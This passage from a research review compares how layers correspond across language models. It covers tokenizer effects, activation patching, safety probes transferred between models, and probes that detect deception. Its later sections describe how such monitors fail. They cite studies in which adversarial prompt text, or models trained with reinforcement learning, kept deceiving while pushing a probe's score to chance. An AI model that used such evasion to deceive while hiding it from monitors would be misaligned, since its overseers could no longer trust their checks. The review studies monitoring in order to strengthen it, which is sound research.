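Using the final token is the simplest option, and by then both models have read the whole text. Wolfram and Schein chose it, as did Sudakov and colleagues. But the final tokens can still differ. If a text ends in "Copenhagen", the final token might be the whole word in model A and "hagen" in model B. This difference matters most in early layers, where activations depend heavily on the token itself. Ending every text with the same punctuation mark would help, provided both tokenizers keep it as a separate token, but this is of little use for a probe that has to detect something in the middle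 of a text.

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces gives each word one vector, but it includes pieces that the model processed before it had seen the whole word. If "Copenhagen" is split into three pieces and only "hagen" carries the information that the word is a city, averaging cuts that signal to a third. Some researchers average over whole texts, as Blayney and colleagues did when they trained probes on multiple-choice questions. This removes the alignment problem, but it also discards any information about where in the text a feature occurred.

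Character offsets keep more positions, and at each one both models have processed the same characters. But the discarded positions are probably concentrated in rare words, names, numbers and languages that one tokenizer splits more finely, so the remaining text makes the models look more alike than they are.

It is worth checking whether the tokenizers differ before using any of these remedies. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that StableLM-2 split every tested word exactly as GPT-4 did, although different companies developed the two models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) groups models by tokenizer before comparing them, and reports that the vocabularies of different tokenizer families often overlap by more than 60% once formatting marks are removed. Two models could split an even larger share of running text alike, since common words are the most likely to be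 in both vocabularies.

### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

There is little direct evidence on how tokenizers affect layer matching. The controlled experiments mostly measure how well models perform. *TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 models with the same architecture, training data and initial parameters but different tokenizers, and tests how they respond to changes in the text. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 combinations of tokenizer and model. In every language tested, the choice of tokenizer had a larger effect than the random seed on how well the models predicted text. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), the average scores of models with different tokenizers differed by up to 5.0 percentage points within one suite.

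These results show that tokenizers matter, but not which layers they affect. The TokSuite models are well suited to testing this because they have the same depth, so layer l should match layer l unless the tokenizer shifts the match. Researchers could align the models' tokens by character offset and compare words that both tokenizers keep whole with words that only one of them splits. If the match shifted only for the split words, and mainly in early layers, that would support the idea that one model is still assembling those words from their pieces. Researchers would also need two models with the same tokenizer and different seeds, to measure how much the match varies when the tokenizer doesn't change.

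*Convergent Evolution* (2026) looked inside models trained to add six-digit numbers, and found that the tokenizer can determine whether a model learns a feature at all. One tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, and the other gave most of them a single token each. With three-digit tokens, the model learned periodic number features, and probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. With six-digit tokens, it learned no such features and the probes failed. A probe that detects even numbers in the first model would therefore have no matching layer in the second, even though both models do the same task. Addition is a narrow task, and models trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

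## Qwen, Mistral and Gemma: the same effect at different depths

Qwen2.5, Mistral-Small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are all ordinary transformers, so a layer is the same kind of unit in each. But an effect found in one can appear at a quite different relative depth in another. Gopal and colleagues saw this when they looked for the counterpart of Qwen's layer 16.

Models were asked whether two names belong to the same person, such as a writer's pseudonym and birth name. Each name appeared either in the Latin alphabet or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of matching pairs in Latin script but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected almost all non-matching pairs in both scripts.

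### Activation patching

Activation patching locates where in the model the script makes this difference. It takes three runs. The model first answers with the names in Latin script, and the researchers save its activations. It then answers the same question with the names in Devanagari. The third run also uses Devanagari, but the researchers overwrite the activations at one layer and one token position with the saved ones, and the model continues from there. They measure how much this raises the margin

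m = logit for "yes" − logit for "no"

where a logit is the model's raw score for an answer. If the margin is −3 in Devanagari, 2 in Latin script and 1 after the patch, the patch has raised it by 4, which is 80% of the gap between the two scripts.

Gopal and colleagues patched only pairs that Qwen got wrong in Devanagari and right in Latin script. Patching the first name had little effect. Patching the second name, the first point at which the model has seen both, had a large one. These are the average changes with Marathi questions:

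| Layer patched | Second name | Question mark | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.80 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 3.02 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 6.21 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 17 | 5.84 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 18 | 0.61 | 2.72 | 11.10 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 18.39 |

The effect at the second name collapses after layer 17, just as the effects at later positions rise. By then, those positions probably already hold the information they use from the second name, so changing it has little effect. The patch carries over everything that the first 16 layers wrote at that position, so the peak doesn't show that layer 16 itself does the comparison. The high values at the final position are unsurprising, since a patch there nearly copies the finished answer.

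A small error in depth can lose the whole effect. Patching layers 15 to 17 together changed Qwen's answer for 30% of the pairs, but patching layers 18 to 20 changed no answers.

### The depth-matched layer in three other models

In the other three models that Gopal and colleagues patched, the layer at the same relative depth as Qwen's layer 16 had almost no effect.

| Model | Layers | Question language | Depth-matched layer | Effect there | Best layer tested | Relative depth of best layer | Effect at best layer |
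|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Marathi | 16 | 6.21 | 16 | 0.57 | 6.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | English | 16 | 4.53 | 16 | 0.57 | 4.53 |
| Mistral-Small | 40 | Marathi | 23 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-Small | 40 | English | 23 | 0.00 | 18 | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | Marathi | 15 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.31 | 2.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | English | 15 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.42 | 2.07 |
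| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | English | 18 | about 0.05 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Anyone who had patched only layer 23 of Mistral-Small would have concluded that the model lacks the effect, which was within 0.02 of zero at every layer from 21 to 29. Gopal and colleagues found it only because they swept layers 11 to 29, the range they had tested in Qwen, rescaled to Mistral-Small's 40 layers.

They also found that a software setting rescaled the layer ranges for multi-layer patches but left the single-layer sweep at Qwen's range, layers 8 to 20, so a run could look depth-matched when it wasn't. The unscaled range would have suited Mistral-Small better, because it includes the English peak at layer 18 and also layers 8 to 10, which the rescaled sweep missed. Mistral-Small's best layer for Marathi was the first in the rescaled sweep, so the true peak may be earlier. Gemma's best layer for Marathi was also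 the first in its sweep, so its true peak may be earlier too.

Choosing the wrong layers can also change the conclusion about which token matters. In Mistral-Small, the Marathi effect averaged over the whole sweep was larger at the second name (0.154) than at the question mark (0.093). But it was larger at the question mark (0.134 against 0.090) when averaged over only layers 14 to 26, a range matched to Qwen's by relative depth.

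### What carried over to the other models

Mistral-Small reproduced the main finding about position: patching the second name moved the margin and patching the first did not. Gemma reproduced it for English, but for Marathi the question mark had the larger effect. The comparison with Gemma is also less direct because Gemma accepts nearly every matching pair, so Gopal and colleagues had to study cases where it wrongly accepted a non-matching one.

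The results are less consistent on whether the patch has to come from a run with the right names. As a control, Gopal and colleagues inserted activations from a run with a different pair of names. In Qwen, activations from the right names raised the margin by 2.09 more than those from the wrong names for Marathi, while the smaller differences for Hindi and English could be chance on the held-out pairs. In Mistral-Small, the difference was clear for English but not for Marathi.

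The effect was also much weaker in Mistral-Small, by a factor of about ten for Marathi and four and a half for English at each model's best layer. Part of this may be a difference in scale, because two models need not use logits of the same size. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, uses a measure that avoids the problem:

recovery = (patched − incorrect) / (correct − incorrect)

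Each term is the logit of the right answer in one of the three runs. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap.

Marín's own patching results need careful interpretation, though. The two runs share a query and differ only in the last word, which is correct in one and incorrect in the other. Copying the correct run's activations at that word into the incorrect run should therefore reproduce the correct run, giving a recovery of 1 at every layer. StableLM-2 1.6B did recover fully at every layer, sometimes beyond 1, but Marín attributed this to a software fault and excluded the model. LLaMA-2 13B showed almost no recovery at any layer, which Marín takes as a sign that no single layer is responsible. Given how Marín describes the method, this result looks at least as suspect as StableLM-2's. The name experiments avoid this problem because the first name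 is still in Devanagari after the patch.

### Rewritten questions that change the answer

A second case involves larger and newer models. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why rewording a multiple-choice question sometimes makes a model switch from a right answer to a wrong one. They used Qwen3-32B, with 64 layers, and Gemma 4 31B, with 60.

Their score predicts which rewrites will cause an error by combining three numbers. The first is the model's margin in favor of the right answer on the original question. The second is the distance between the final token's activations for the original and the rewrite at the start of a chosen window of layers. The third is the gain, roughly the distance at the end of the window divided by the distance at the start. If the distance grows from 10 to 15, the gain is 1.5.

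The best window was layers 52 to 54 in Qwen (relative depth 0.81 to 0.84) and layers 38 to 45 in Gemma (0.63 to 0.75). Matching by relative depth would put Qwen's window at about layers 49 to 51 in Gemma. Hu and colleagues fitted the score on one model and tested it on the other, with both choices of window. The table gives the AUCs, where 0.5 is again chance.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Qwen's relative window in both | Each model's own window |
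|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B | 0.811 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B | 0.891 | 0.943 |

Hu and colleagues chose Gemma's window using Gemma's outcomes, which favours the last column. This bias is most serious when Gemma is the test model, because its errors are then used both in choosing the window and in evaluating the result. When Qwen is the test model, both columns use measurements from Qwen's layers 52 to 54, and only the Gemma data used for fitting change. The rise from 0.891 to 0.943 is therefore better evidence that the relative-depth window was a poor choice for Gemma.

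Depth may be only part of the reason, since Gemma's own window spans seven layers and Qwen's only two. Hu and colleagues measured Gemma at seven depths, all from the midpoint onwards, so its window's location is approximate. Still, the relative-depth window seems to have added little in Gemma. The answer margin alone, which needs no internal activations, reached 0.787 on Gemma in a slightly different evaluation.

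They also patched Qwen's final token at layer 54. Replacing its activations with those for the original question corrected 80.7% of 187 wrong answers, and moving them halfway there corrected 51.3%. This shows that the difference in activations at that layer affects the answer, but patching the final token so late would probably work at neighbouring layers too.

### Late effects that line up better

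Relative depth worked much better in a study of counting. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Three answered incorrectly, giving 8, 14 and 8, although probes could read the correct count from their activations. Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after each part of a layer to find the step that changed the provisional answer to the wrong number. In all three models, that step was a feed-forward network in a late layer.

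| Model | Layers | First layer with a number as its prediction | Layer that settles on the wrong count | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 13 | 14 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 22 | 26 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 21 | 24 | 0.86 |

Matching layer 14 of the smallest model by relative depth gives layer 24.5 in the other two, which is within two layers of the correct layer in each. But the method could hardly have found a large difference, because the logit lens showed no numbers until 75 to 81% of the way through, which left only four candidate layers in the 16-layer model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the wrong answer also first appears at layer 22 (relative depth 0.79), disappears, and returns at layer 26.

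The causal evidence is also mixed. Removing the feed-forward output at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 1B left the answer for ten apples at 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the output at layer 26 with an average changed the answer from 14 to 11, which was closer but still wrong. Venkatesh ran most of this analysis on a single prompt per condition.

Marín found a similar contrast between middle and late effects. The study used probes in six models to detect whether a query had been completed with the right or the wrong word. It used the logit lens to find where the preference for the wrong word was strongest after the model had been given that word.

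| Model | Layers | Depth of best probe | Depth of strongest preference for the wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 24 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Across the models, the position of the late effect varies by 0.15 of the depth and that of the best probe by 0.31. One plausible reason is that every model has to produce a prediction at its last layer, which fixes the end of the process but leaves the middle free to shift.

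Comparisons of whole representations fit this picture. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) found that, besides the dip in agreement a quarter of the way through its five models, linear maps between layers at the same relative depth worked worse in the middle. At the last layer, a text's mapped representation was closest to the other model's representation of the same text, out of 32 texts, in 82 to 85% of cases, compared with 56 to 67% between a quarter and three quarters of the depth.

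Mismatched depths could explain the lower scores in the middle, but so could the fact that two directions accounted for at least 98% of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers. A few tokens with massive activations could produce this pattern. In three of the transformers, the arrangement of the texts also changed sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last, so a match that misses by one layer could be poor even near the output.

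### Family, training data or size

Size alone can't explain the shifts. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B are similar in size, but the name effect peaks at 0.57 of the depth in Qwen and 0.25 in Llama, though the Llama figure comes from only 15 pairs. Marín's three Llama models show no steady trend with size either. Their best probes are at 0.41, 0.45 and 0.35 of the depth for 1, 3 and 13 billion parameters, contrary to a figure caption in the paper that describes the peak as getting deeper with size.

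Family looks more promising, since those three Llama models differ by 0.10 and the full set by 0.31. But every other family has only one model, and the Llama models come from two generations with different training data. Marín acknowledges that the sample can't separate family from size.

Even if family matters, a fixed correction for each family wouldn't solve the problem. In Mistral-Small, the name effect peaks five layers before the depth-matched layer for English questions and at least twelve layers before it for Marathi questions. The model's parameters are the same for both, so the difference must come from the input. In Qwen, by contrast, the peak stays at layer 16 or 17 in all three languages.

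Training data might explain why some models are more sensitive to the language of the question. Sarvam-M would be a good test because it is the same size as Mistral-Small and its developers adapted it for Indian languages from a slightly later Mistral release, but only one Marathi pair met the conditions for patching it. The tokenizer could also contribute. Qwen splits a Devanagari name into 16.5 tokens on average, compared with 10.1 for Llama and 9.3 for Gemma, so it may need more layers to assemble the name. Repeating the patching on several sizes of Qwen2.5 would show how much size contributes while keeping the family and tokenizer constant.

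### The cost of checking every layer

Testing all 40 layers of Mistral-Small on 60 pairs takes 2,400 patched runs per language at one token position, while testing only the depth-matched layer takes 60. The difference in computation is about half the difference in runs, because the layers below a patch don't change and researchers can reuse their results. Each run reads only a short prompt and generates no text. Gopal and colleagues tested 19 layers on 60 pairs, or 1,140 runs per language.

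A coarser search would take even fewer runs. In Qwen, the Marathi effect was at least 1.8 at every layer from 12 to 17, so testing every fourth layer would have found it, and a few more runs around the best of those layers would have located the peak. The search should start at the first layer, given what the sweep of Mistral-Small may have missed.

Finding suitable examples can be harder than paying for the runs. Llama 3.1 8B had no usable pairs in Marathi because it mostly failed to follow the instructions in that language. As with similarity scores, the best of 40 layers will look somewhat better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by using some of the pairs to choose the layer and the rest to measure the effect.

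How precisely layers need to be matched depends on what they will be used for. At the question mark in Qwen, probes that detect matching names had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs) of 0.87 to 0.91 at the layers reported between 8 and 20, so a probe there could be several layers off and lose almost no accuracy. But a patch to the second name loses about 90% of its effect between layers 17 and 18.

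## Safety probes moved from one model to another

Training a safety probe requires collecting texts, labelling which ones are harmful, and recording the model's activations on them. Developers would like to do this once and reuse the probe when they replace the model.

Copying a probe's weights from one model to another doesn't work, even between models of the same shape. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos moved probes directly from one to the other at the same layer. The probes predicted either the model's answer to a multiple-choice question or the correct answer. Their average AUC was 0.48, no better than chance, compared with 0.97 for probes tested on the model they were trained on. Matching the layers didn't help because the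 two residual streams have different axes.

### Transfer through a fitted map

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, get around this with a linear map. They trained a linear probe on the activations of their source model, Qwen2.5-7B, for each of five concepts: toxicity, jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules), harmful content, content that breaks a moderation policy, and sentiment in film reviews. Sentiment is not a safety concept, but it makes a useful comparison. They also trained six probes for narrower kinds of harm.

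Lee and Kondor then ran both models on the same set of about 21,000 texts and fit a regression to predict Qwen's activations from the target model's. The regression predicts only the directions that the probes can detect. A probe with weights w computes w · h from an activation vector h, so it can't detect any change in h at right angles to w, and eleven probes together can detect changes along at most eleven directions. To monitor the target model, Lee and Kondor pass its activations through the regression and run Qwen's probes on the result, which requires no labeled examples for the target.

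Moving a probe between models requires choosing both the source layer on which to train the probe and the target layer that feeds the map. Lee and Kondor normally use the layer at 75% of each model's depth, which is layer 21 in Qwen 7B, layer 36 of 48 in Qwen 14B and layer 24 of 32 in Mistral 7B. The table gives the AUCs at those layers. The untrained network is Qwen 7B with random weights, used as the target. The last column gives results for a classifier that uses only which words and word pairs a text contains.

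| Concept | Qwen 7B itself | Qwen 14B | Mistral 7B | Untrained network | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 | not reported |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

Most of the probes performed nearly as well after the transfer, even to a model from another developer. But for jailbreaking and moderation, the word-based classifier did better than the transferred probes, so the scores alone are weak evidence of a deep similarity between the models. Lee and Kondor show that the word-based classifier is less robust. On a test set where toxic and harmless texts use similar vocabulary, its AUC for toxicity fell to 0.706, while a probe transferred to Qwen 3B scored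 0.852. For jailbreaking, the word-based classifier still did better on this kind of test, scoring 0.828 against the probe's 0.778.

How well a probe transfers depends heavily on the texts used to fit the map. When the map was fitted only on film reviews, a toxicity probe moved from Qwen 7B to Qwen 3B scored 0.596, while the sentiment probe scored 0.966. Toxicity hardly varies in film reviews, so they gave the regression almost no information about how to map it.

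### Which pairs of layers work

Lee and Kondor also tried four layers of each model in every combination. These are the AUCs averaged over the five concepts, with Qwen 14B as the target:

| Qwen 7B layer | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.815 | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.633 |
| 14 | 0.838 | 0.929 | 0.914 | 0.858 |
| 21 | 0.821 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| 28 | 0.846 | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.919 |

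And with Mistral 7B as the target:

| Qwen 7B layer | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.629 | 0.593 | 0.626 | 0.606 |
| 14 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.876 | 0.851 |
| 21 | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.839 |
| 28 | 0.905 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.923 |

Depth-matched pairs lie on the diagonal of each table. If they were true counterparts, their scores should stand out, but they barely do. In Qwen 14B, layer 24 is the best target for all four source layers, including the first and last. In Mistral, the target layer hardly matters, since the scores within each row differ by at most 0.036. Changing the source layer from 7 to 28 raises the score by at least 0.27 for every target layer.

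Small differences between AUCs in these tables mean little. For Mistral, the pair of layers at 75% of both models' depth has an AUC of 0.867, but the five AUCs reported for what should be the same pair average 0.832. This may be because Lee and Kondor vary the set of probes and the texts between experiments.

### Why so many layers work

The target layer has to do less than the word "alignment" suggests. Let T be the map, h(s) the source activation on a text and h(t) the target activation. The transferred probe's score is

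w · T h(t) = v · h(t), where v = Tᵀw

Because the regression is linear, fitting T and then applying w gives the same v as choosing v directly to minimise

Σ [w · h(s) − v · h(t)]² + α‖v‖²

summed over the shared texts, where α is a small penalty on large weights. The transferred probe is therefore a new linear probe trained at the target layer, with the source probe's scores in place of human labels. If Qwen's toxicity probe gives three texts the scores 2, 0 and −2, the regression looks for weights on Mistral's activations that give 2, 0 and −2.

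A target layer passes this test if it contains the information in a form that linear weights can read, even if it isn't the counterpart of the source layer. Many layers meet this condition for a property of the input text, because what an early layer writes to the residual stream usually stays there.

This also helps explain the one bad cell for Qwen 14B. Layer 48 scores 0.919 with a source probe from layer 28, so layer 48 can't be the problem. The scores of the layer 7 probe must partly reflect something that layer 48 no longer represents linearly. At layer 7, the last token's activation probably still depends heavily on the token itself. That could be why the layer 7 probes do so badly in Mistral, whose tokenizer differs from Qwen's, but Lee and Kondor did not test this explanation.

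Lee and Kondor prove that a linear relationship exists in one special case. If two models of equal width give every possible output the same score on every input, an invertible linear map relates their last-layer activations, provided the output matrices have full rank and the activations span the whole space. Qwen 7B and Mistral have different widths and give different outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It also doesn't cover middle layers, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge.

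When a property is readable at many layers, the choice of best layer can be close to arbitrary. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models to detect whether a system prompt had told the model to lie. The best layers were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62, or relative depths of 0.31, 0.97, 0.48 and 0.44. These differences don't establish that the relevant computation happens at different relative depths in different models. The best probes all had AUCs of at least 0.998, and when Kumar resampled the data for the largest model, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61.

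### Readable and used information

A probe can read information from a layer's activations even if the model doesn't use it there, meaning that changing it wouldn't change what the model does. Suppose layer 10 writes a signal for "this request is harmful" to the residual stream and layer 12 uses it to determine whether the model refuses. A probe may still read the signal perfectly at layer 30, but erasing it there could leave the refusal unchanged. Similarly, in Qwen, probes for matching names worked at layers where patching the second name had almost no effect.

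A high transfer score shows only that a probe can read the information in both models. To test whether the target uses that information, researchers would have to add or remove the direction v in the target's activations and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. If v has no more effect than the random direction, the target may still use the information, because the weights that best read a property are often not the direction that best changes it.

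Lee and Kondor used transferred probes to select which answer a user would see. The target model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the system returned the one with the lowest risk score, or refused if all eight scored too high. The share of harmful prompts that got a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% for Qwen 3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% for Mistral. The two systems refused 6% and 5% of harmless prompts, respectively. This filtering is useful in practice, but it acts only on finished answers, so the result isn't evidence that the model itself uses the direction.

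### Shared anchors instead of a map

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map altogether. They give every model the same few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe any new text by its angle to each anchor:

R(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

If a text is 20° from one anchor and 70° from another in both models, a probe receives (20, 70) from both, even if their activations have different widths. A probe trained on one model can then be used on the other without further training.

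Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one long vector and measure angles between those vectors, so they don't have to choose which layer of one model to match with which layer of the other. They don't rescale the layers first, so layers with longer activations count for more. If three layers have activations of length 1, 2 and 10, the last accounts for 95% of the squared length and largely determines the angle. Residual stream activations usually get longer with depth, so the all-layer method may mostly compare late layers.

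In the multiple-choice tasks, the probes predicted either the model's choice or the correct option just before the model answered. In the safety tasks, they predicted whether Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, would label the model's answer unsafe. In mathematics, they predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether it would be correct. The next table compares transferred probes with probes trained on the target model. Bakker and Louizos chose which source model's probe to transfer by testing the candidates on other labelled models, never on the target.

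| Property and dataset | Ordinary probe trained on target | Anchor probe trained on target | Transferred anchor probe | Share of above-chance AUC kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
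| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The last column is (transferred AUC − 0.5) / (anchor AUC − 0.5), where the anchor is the probe trained on the target. Bakker and Louizos report that transfer keeps at least 85% on average within each kind of task, but some datasets fall well below that.

AUC also understates how much worse transferred probes perform when a monitor has to keep false alarms rare. At a threshold that flags 10% of safe answers, the BeaverTails probes trained on the target model caught 82% of unsafe answers, while the transferred ones caught 63.5%. If 50 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, the transferred probe would catch about 32 of them instead of 41, and either probe would raise 95 false alarms.

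Bakker and Louizos also trained single-layer probes. They chose the depth by validation on labelled data from the source models, then read the target at the same relative depth. These probes did not consistently beat the all-layer version in any of the three kinds of task. If poorly matched layers were the main cause of the losses, choosing the depth carefully should have helped more. But this procedure assumes that the best relative depth is the same in both models, so another layer in the target might work better.

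Some transferred probes failed even though the target model contained the relevant information. On GPT-OSS-20B, transferred probes predicted correct mathematics solutions with an AUC of only 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, which may have changed the angles, but it also differs from the source models in other ways. The transferred probes also did badly on the safety tasks with GPT-OSS, though the BeaverTails result rests on only about three unsafe answers in a test set of 200 (1.5%).

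On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the losses came mostly from one target, Llama 3.2 3B. Its own probe could identify the correct option, but probes from the other five models averaged 0.464. Llama 3.2 3B was also the least accurate model, choosing the correct option 55.8% of the time. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, probes for the correct option transferred better to more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

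One possible reason is that the transferred probes partly detect which option the model is about to choose. Probes for the model's choice transferred almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.983. An accurate model usually chooses the correct option, so detecting its choice is enough for a good score, but detecting the choice is nearly useless in a model that is right 55.8% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that detected only the choice would score about 0.87 on MMLU, and the transferred probes scored 0.962. The probes may also detect the model's confidence.

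The same explanation would fit a result from transferring probes between model sizes. A probe for the correct option trained on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on Llama 3.1 70B, close to the 0.960 scored by a probe trained on the 70B model itself. The 70B probe scored 0.505 on the 1B model. If the 1B probe mostly detects which option the model will choose, it should work better on a model that chooses correctly more often. Such a probe would be a poor monitor for truth, since it would miss cases where the model confidently picks a falsehood. Testing the transferred probes only on questions the target model gets wrong would show how much they depend on its choice.

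### Probes moved between kinds of deception

Neither Lee and Kondor nor Bakker and Louizos moved a deception probe between models. Kumar tested whether deception probes recognise more than one kind of deception, which a transferred probe would also need to do. The three kinds were false answers to factual questions, lies told while playing a character, and statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. Kumar used each probe only in the model it was trained on, and repeated the experiment in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

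Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind but often failed on the others. These are the AUCs for the 27B model:

| Trained on | False answers | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 is far from chance. The probe usually ranks honest statements as more deceptive than deceptive ones, so reversing its ranking would give 0.85. As with the truth directions in Llama 2 13B, the probe may have learned a feature that correlates with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

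Kumar then tested whether the poor results came from using the wrong layer. Each probe had been tested at the layer best for its own kind of deception. For the 12B and 27B models, Kumar first moved the probe's weights to the layer best for the other kind, then retrained the probe there on its original data. The table gives the averages over all six combinations.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
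|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 0.711 | 0.602 |
| Same weights, other kind's best layer | 0.622 | 0.441 |
| Retrained at that layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |
| Net change | −0.048 | −0.028 |

Moving to the supposedly better layer made the average slightly worse. Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception differ in their geometry and that mismatched layers do not cause the failures. The evidence is reasonable, but it covers only one alternative layer per combination, and a third layer might work for both kinds. The first row of figures should also repeat the earlier transfer test, but it differs without explanation from that test's six scores, which average 0.575 for the 12B model and 0.418 for the 27B model.

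Kumar's experiments also suggest that the choice of layer can affect robustness. The 27B model's false-answer probe at layer 27 failed when the system prompt also asked for a style, such as writing like a pirate, with an average AUC of 0.485 over eight styles. In a later experiment, a probe at layer 34, trained without styled examples, averaged 0.918 over the same styles. Kumar attributes the difference to the change of layer, but something else may have changed too, because the 4B model's average also rose, from 0.759 to 0.910, with no reported change of layer. Both of the 27B model's layers were nearly perfect on ordinary text, so a test without styles could not have shown which was more robust. Adding examples in four styles to the training data raised the AUC on the other four to 0.983.

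Even a probe that still works when the style changes may not detect deception itself. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers to factual questions may not have been lies, because the model gave the right answer despite its instructions. The probe scored these as deceptive as reliably as it did the successful lies, with AUCs of 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27B model. It evidently detects that the model has been instructed to deceive. That could be useful for a monitor, but the probe might miss a model that deceives without being told to.

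A model or a user might also try to evade the probe. Kumar cites two studies of this. In Bailey and colleagues (2025), adding adversarial text to a prompt made probes miss almost all cases. In Gupta and Jenner (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning learned to keep deceiving while lowering a probe's score to chance. Ordinary transfer tests don't include attempts at evasion, so a high score doesn't show whether the probe would withstand them.

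### Concepts that the source lacks

A transferred probe can detect only what the source probe learned to detect. Lee and Kondor tested a mild version of this problem, in which the source model represents a concept but none of the probes used to build the map covers it. They removed the sentiment probe from the set of eleven and kept only the part of its direction that the other ten could detect, which was 0.1% of its squared length. The resulting probe scored 0.490 in Mistral. When the map predicted Qwen's whole activation instead, the original sentiment probe scored 0.972.

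Lee and Kondor call cases like the second "silent failures", because the whole-activation method gives no sign that the other probes don't cover the concept. They found five among 21 concepts. The name is misleading, since these probes worked well on the target. The restricted map failed because it had discarded the direction they needed. The restricted map's advantage is that anyone can compute, without labels from the target, what share of a direction it keeps. Across 18 concepts, this share correlated with the transferred probe's AUC at 0.74 to 0.80.

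Jailbreaking was an odd exception. The restricted map kept only 17% of Qwen's jailbreaking direction, but the AUC in Mistral rose from 0.669 to 0.922. The information was clearly readable in Mistral, and most of Qwen's direction had been making detection worse.

If the source model doesn't represent a concept, it has no direction for that concept to transfer. The smallest Qwen3 models, for example, rarely have active features for planning a later word. A probe trained on one of them would be unlikely to learn to detect planning in the 14B model, even if probes for toxicity and sentiment transferred well between the same two models.

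Deception adds a difficulty that toxicity doesn't have. A toxic text is toxic whichever model reads it, so the source model's scores can serve as labels for the target. But when the target writes a lie and the source reads it, only the target is lying, so the source's score reflects how it processes someone else's statement. Bakker and Louizos come closer to addressing this, because they monitor each model on its own answers. A direct test would transfer a deception probe in the same way and score it on lies the target tells without being instructed to lie.

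## Steering directions and explanation tools moved to larger models

Safety probes transferred about equally well between many different pairs of layers, because a probe works wherever the information is readable. A steering direction has to change what the model does, so later layers must respond to the added vector. If researchers add the vector too late, the layers that would have used it have already run, and if they add it too early, the model may not yet represent the behaviour in that form. Steering is therefore likely to depend more on the choice of layer than probing does, except where neighbouring layers are interchangeable.

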